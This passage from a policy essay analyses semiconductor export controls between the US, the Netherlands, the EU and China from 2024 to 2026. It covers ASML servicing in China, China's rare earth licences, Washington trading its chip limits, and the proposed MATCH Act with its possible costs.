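
It had two main reasons. First, Europe has more bargaining power than it tends to assume, because Washington can't simply impose its own rules on European equipment makers, which might respond by removing American technology from their products. Second, Europe's interests differ from America's. The Centre for European Reform pointed out that Apple and Google need the most advanced chips, which come from East Asia, while European demand is mostly for simpler chips for cars and industrial machinery. Cheap Chinese versions of these simpler chips could be a "boon" for European manufacturers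 in the short term.

The first reason holds better for some companies than for others. ASML would find it very hard to do without its American-made lasers. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter's study answers the second. A carmaker gains from cheap Chinese chips at first, but if they drive European chipmakers out of the market, it ends up depending on China for parts it can't do without. This answer doesn't support longer control lists, however. Arcesati and Hmaidi warned in 2022 that controls on advanced equipment were pushing Chinese chipmakers into mature chips. Gunter's worry about Chinese overcapacity is therefore a better reason for tariffs or support for European producers than for a wider ban on equipment.

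Clingendael Spectator argued that the costs of following the American limits were much higher for European chip companies than for American ones, and that an EU that wants to act independently should not undercut ASML, one of the few companies on which the whole industry depends. In September 2024, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called the American restrictions increasingly "economically motivated" and said it was getting "harder and harder" to argue that they were about national security, as van Gerven reported in *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"* (2024).

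Fouquet has an obvious interest in the matter, and the sales figures do not support the fear that ASML would soon be short of money for research. Autonomy is also an argument for Europe to have its own controls. ECFR drew that conclusion and urged the EU to set its own red lines for technology trade with China. A government without a policy will end up reacting to the American one, which is roughly what happened to the Dutch in October 2023. *Export controls*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, recommends that Washington avoid coercing its allies and that Europe mend its fragmented system.

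By the summer of 2024, the American and Dutch governments were arguing about the servicing of ASML machines in China. Domino Theory cited reports that Washington was threatening to use the foreign direct product rule to make the Dutch restrict servicing, but doubted whether Washington could legally do so. Chinese fabs can prepare for a ban on new machines by buying early, and they can store some spare parts, but they would still need ASML's engineers. Limits on servicing would therefore reduce the value of the machines they had already bought. ASML would lose service income from those machines as well as new sales, and its Chinese customers would have a pressing reason to look for another supplier.

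## Chinese counter-controls and a changed Washington, 2025 and 2026

The dispute over servicing was unresolved when Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. By June, a large expansion of US controls on ASML's exports to China appeared "imminent", according to *Tech War 2.0*, a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies (Teer, 2025). Teer, who had spoken to European industry representatives and policymakers, reports that Washington was pushing to halt servicing and perhaps the supply of spare parts. The expansion did not happen that year. China had begun to ration rare earths, and Washington made concessions on technology to get them.

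### China's rare earth licences

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need to make powerful magnets for electric motors, sensors and weapons. China mines about 71% of them. In April 2025, days after Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for some magnets that contain them. The controlled metals include samarium, which the aerospace industry needs, and terbium, which goes into naval sonar.

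Gunter was fairly relaxed about China's controls at first. In Table.Media's interview *How does China benefit from the tariff dispute with the US* (6 April 2025), he said that controls on rare earths could cause short-term disruption but were "technically solvable", for instance with subsidies or new refineries in the United States. He thought Beijing was announcing controls without applying them at scale, and was holding many tools back partly because China would lose jobs and investment by using them. He said the West would have a real problem only if China used them fully at a better moment.

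Within two months the disruption was shutting down production lines, the European Association of Automotive Suppliers reported in June. By September, when Arcesati and Gunter published their comment on the licences, companies were telling MERICS that supply had improved. Beijing seemed to be approving enough for current production but not for stockpiles, and Western arms makers were having a harder time than civilian companies.

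Arcesati and Gunter think Beijing had several purposes for the controls. The most obvious was to retaliate against foreign trade measures. Washington responded by entering negotiations. Beijing also used the controls to press the EU, before their July summit, to end its tariffs on subsidised Chinese electric cars, but the EU did not do so. Another purpose was to protect China's industrial lead. The rules cover the technology for making magnets as well as the minerals, and they add to an older export ban on refining equipment. The licences also give foreign companies a reason to move production to China, since a company that makes a civilian part there can export the part instead of the raw material. Arcesati and Gunter consider such a move risky, because the part could later face a new Chinese control or a tariff elsewhere. They also raise the possibility that Beijing wants to weaken Western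 arms production or limit support for Ukraine. This is the most speculative motive, though they note that the Chinese government told the EU it did not want Russia to lose the war.

Their main argument is about why nobody outside China steps in. Suppose, with invented prices, that a European company could refine a rare earth for €60 a kilogram, and that Chinese licensing has pushed the European price up to €100. A refinery looks profitable. But it takes years and a lot of money to build, and once it opens Beijing can grant licences freely and let the price fall to €40, so that the refinery loses €20 on every kilogram. Investors can foresee this and don't build it, so Beijing may never have to carry out the threat.

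For this reason, Arcesati and Gunter do not expect high prices to bring in new suppliers. They are equally doubtful about talks. The EU and China had recently agreed to strengthen their dialogue on export controls, but any concession from Beijing would leave European industries dependent on its goodwill, because it could tighten licensing again.

They want governments to intervene, first by quickly implementing the Critical Raw Materials Act, the EU's law for reducing such dependencies. They also list subsidies, financing and regulatory help for companies that diversify, and import quotas requiring European companies to buy a fixed share from non-Chinese producers. Governments could also act as buyers of last resort at set prices, as Washington has done for Mountain Pass, the only American rare earth producer.

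These remedies differ in who pays and in how well they address the threat. A one-off subsidy would help build the imaginary refinery but would not keep it open after the price fell. A guaranteed price of €60 would keep it open, but if the government resold the metal at €40, taxpayers would pay €20 million a year for 1,000 tonnes. A quota could also keep the refinery open, but manufacturers and their customers would pay more for the metal. Arcesati and Gunter accept that every option has a cost and say that inaction would cost far more. They give no figures for either, though the shutdowns in June make the claim plausible.

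The September comment is much gloomier than the April interview, but the two are compatible, because a shortage that is technically solvable can persist if nobody expects to make money by solving it.

### Washington trades its controls

Earlier in 2025 the Trump administration had banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a cut-down AI chip designed for the Chinese market. After China cut mineral supplies, the administration allowed the H20 again, on condition that Nvidia hand over 15% of the revenue. In December Trump offered China the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee. The administration also eased restrictions on chip-design software and jet engines, as Arcesati recounts in *Avoiding a race to the bottom*.

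In October 2025 China copied the reach of American law by claiming jurisdiction over potentially any product in the world that contains Chinese rare earths or was made with related Chinese technology. These two criteria closely match the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. Beijing suspended the expanded controls for twelve months after Trump met President Xi Jinping.

Arcesati and Gunter point out that Brussels kept its car tariffs despite the same pressure that led Washington to loosen its limits on the H20. If anything, the comparison understates how much Washington conceded, because governments routinely bargain over tariffs, whereas successive US administrations had presented the chip limits as a matter of national security and therefore not negotiable.

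This weakens the case for following American rules. European governments had accepted lost sales because they shared a security interest with the United States. Schreinemacher, for example, cited "justified worries" about military use. If Washington now sells exemptions, a European company that gives up business in China may only be handing it to an American competitor. Teer warns that Washington can strike bargains with Beijing that benefit American exporters while keeping the legal tools to block European ones.

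An American rule that Washington later delayed also hurt Europe. In September 2025 the US government extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a maker of mature chips in the Netherlands, partly because of pressure from this rule. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants as far away as Mexico.

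Europe still has a reason to keep its own controls. A DUV machine that helps China make chips for its military does so whatever Nvidia sells, although one more machine matters less if China can buy better chips. Arcesati, writing without Gunter, argues against offering Beijing looser DUV controls in exchange for minerals. She thinks trading real security interests for economic relief would set a dangerous precedent, and that American rules would block many of the sales anyway. She also opposes tightening controls just to gain leverage, because this would invite retaliation and further damage a tool meant for security.

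The argument for letting Washington decide where the limits lie has weakened. A European government that controls DUV machines now needs security reasons that would still hold if the Americans changed their minds. But defying American rules is probably not a realistic option for companies. People in the European chip industry told Teer that their companies would comply with future US controls whatever the EU said. When the EU tried in 2018 to shield its oil companies from US sanctions on Iran, they ignored the attempt and left the country's oil reserves undeveloped.

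### The MATCH Act

While the president was trading controls away, members of Congress from both parties sought to extend them by introducing the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers on 2 April 2026. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their machines, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The department would do this by expanding the foreign direct product rule, a step that Arcesati and Hmaidi had warned against in 2022.

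The bill bans the sale of certain machines to anyone in China, whatever chips the buyer makes. The original list named immersion DUV machines and tools that etch chips at very low temperatures, but an amendment removed the etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The bill also restricts equipment for particular Chinese facilities. The original text, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), asks allies to require licences for exporting equipment to these facilities and for servicing it there, "with a licensing policy of denial".

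This would take much more control from the Dutch government than the American rule of October 2023 did. The Dutch government escaped that rule in 2024 by putting the same machines on its own list, and it still decided who could buy them. Under the original bill, it would also have to refuse the licences. ASML would lose its sales of immersion machines to Chinese fabs that make only mature chips. Both governments had so far allowed those sales.

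The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By then, negotiators had softened the servicing terms. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

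As of 4 December the MATCH Act was not law, and congressional leaders had not released the final defence package. The act's chances look good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Passage is not certain, though, because in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar chip measure removed from the package.

The other two bills would narrow the gap between Washington's treatment of Nvidia and its treatment of ASML. One would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The other would have the Commerce Department require exporters to track where their chips end up. Washington would still consider H200 sales case by case. This exemption is worth less than European critics suggest, because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue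 from China. It still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from weaker chips.

The Dutch response has been much sharper than in 2023, when Schreinemacher told parliament that the Americans were free to act on their own assessment. The current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected in May 2026 to the bill's reach beyond US borders and its possible effect on Dutch companies' market position. In November the foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". Faisal (2026) reported in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* that Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he would raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

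CSIS is also critical, saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and is therefore poorly placed to reach new ones. The Dutch government controlled goods outside the Wassenaar list on its own with its 2023 rule, so CSIS is wrong to say that it cannot. Its concern about memory chips is better founded, because China's two main producers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML machines, and a sudden end to deliveries or servicing would push up prices during a worldwide shortage.

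### What a ban would cost, and whether it would work

Estimates of ASML's losses vary widely. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that the company's service revenue in China is usually put at $1–1.5 billion a year, but that up to $9 billion in total sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the revenue loss Dassen described would be nearly three quarters of its Chinese business. He presumably assumes that customers would stop buying machines that nobody could service. An analyst quoted by Reuters expected a single-digit percentage loss from the new rules.

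Servicing matters so much because Chinese chipmakers have prepared for a ban on new machines. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that without ASML's maintenance the share of working chips would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. December's softer terms would therefore let Washington decide, machine by machine, how much of China's existing capacity keeps running.

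ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that tighter limits would speed up Chinese competitors. In an interview with Reuters, he imagined someone left in a desert without food and asked, "How long does it take you to make your own garden?" *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the interview at length. Fouquet also said that the DUV machines ASML sells to China use technology from 2015. That is a weak argument for allowing the sales, because Chinese engineers have used these machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

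John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use the machines to build up its own industry anyway and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market". His prediction is consistent with Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter's account of how Beijing treats foreign companies that lose their lead, and with a Chinese rule of December 2025 that requires fabs to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. But CSIS estimates that domestic production meets only about 1% of China's lithography needs.

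Both sides can cite that 1% figure. It suggests Chinese companies want to replace ASML but can't do so quickly, which makes Fouquet's warning less pressing. It also means ASML could keep selling for years before Beijing pushed it out. A servicing ban might change this, because Chinese engineers who could no longer get help from ASML would have a strong reason to take the machines apart and copy them. Moolenaar's side has the stronger argument about where China is heading, but nobody has shown how much a ban would speed up its progress.

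Supporters of the bill also have commercial reasons. In the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, complains that Chinese buyers use front companies to get around the current rules, which is a reason for a countrywide ban. He also complains that weaker allied controls put "American companies last", which will do little to persuade Europeans who already suspect, as Fouquet does, that the restrictions are economically motivated.

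Beijing has also made compliance riskier. Decrees adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. In 2023 Gunter had described companies under pressure from both capitals to change their business plans. Now a company such as ASML could break Chinese law by following American law, or American law by following Chinese law.

### European policy since 2025

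The EU has moved towards a more standardised control list, according to CSIS, but it still has no common licensing authority, and national practice varies considerably. Arcesati found that Germany's licensed dual-use exports to China fell steadily from 2021 to 2024, while the value of French licences doubled between 2022 and 2024. She suspects there is room for tighter licensing and cites a Commission figure that governments refused licences for only 0.03% of EU exports in 2022. That figure is weak evidence because most exports don't need a licence.

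Teer and Arcesati both want the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument to retaliate against economic pressure from Beijing. Teer wants Europe to be able to threaten to withhold its technology as well as access to its market. Arcesati prefers duties, quotas and import licences, over which Brussels has strong powers, and would keep dual-use technology out of the bargaining. Her approach is easier to carry out because the Dutch government wouldn't have to risk ASML's sales, or the French government Airbus's, for a common European policy.

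Gunter's advice in this period was mostly about trade. In the April 2025 interview, he recommended responding quickly to China's growing export surplus, possibly with higher tariffs, and signing more trade agreements, even imperfect ones. He suggested, for example, that the EU could restrict Chinese textiles to help Indonesian producers if Indonesia restricted Chinese electric cars to help European carmakers. A MERICS podcast from the same month, *The China-US trade war and implications for the EU, with Jacob Gunter*, also covered the way forward for Europe.

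Gunter's tone had become more urgent by February 2026. In *Without decisive action, defeatist Europe is heading toward growing dependence on China* (2026), an opinion piece for Table.Media, he called on executives and politicians to treat derisking as far more pressing. He argued that only heavy investment and changes of course now would spare Europe greater pain later. In March he contributed an article on China's trade surplus and overcapacity to *Dealing With a Two-Faced China* (Godement, Gunter and colleagues, 2026), an issue of the Institut Montaigne's quarterly on China.

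Derisking of this kind directly affects the chip controls, even though it concerns other goods. The Dutch government has to weigh Chinese retaliation whenever it restricts ASML, and Beijing can retaliate most strongly by restricting minerals that European factories cannot yet buy in sufficient quantity elsewhere. New suppliers would make it safer for the Dutch to tighten their controls, but would help them much less in refusing an American demand, because ASML would still depend on lasers from San Diego.
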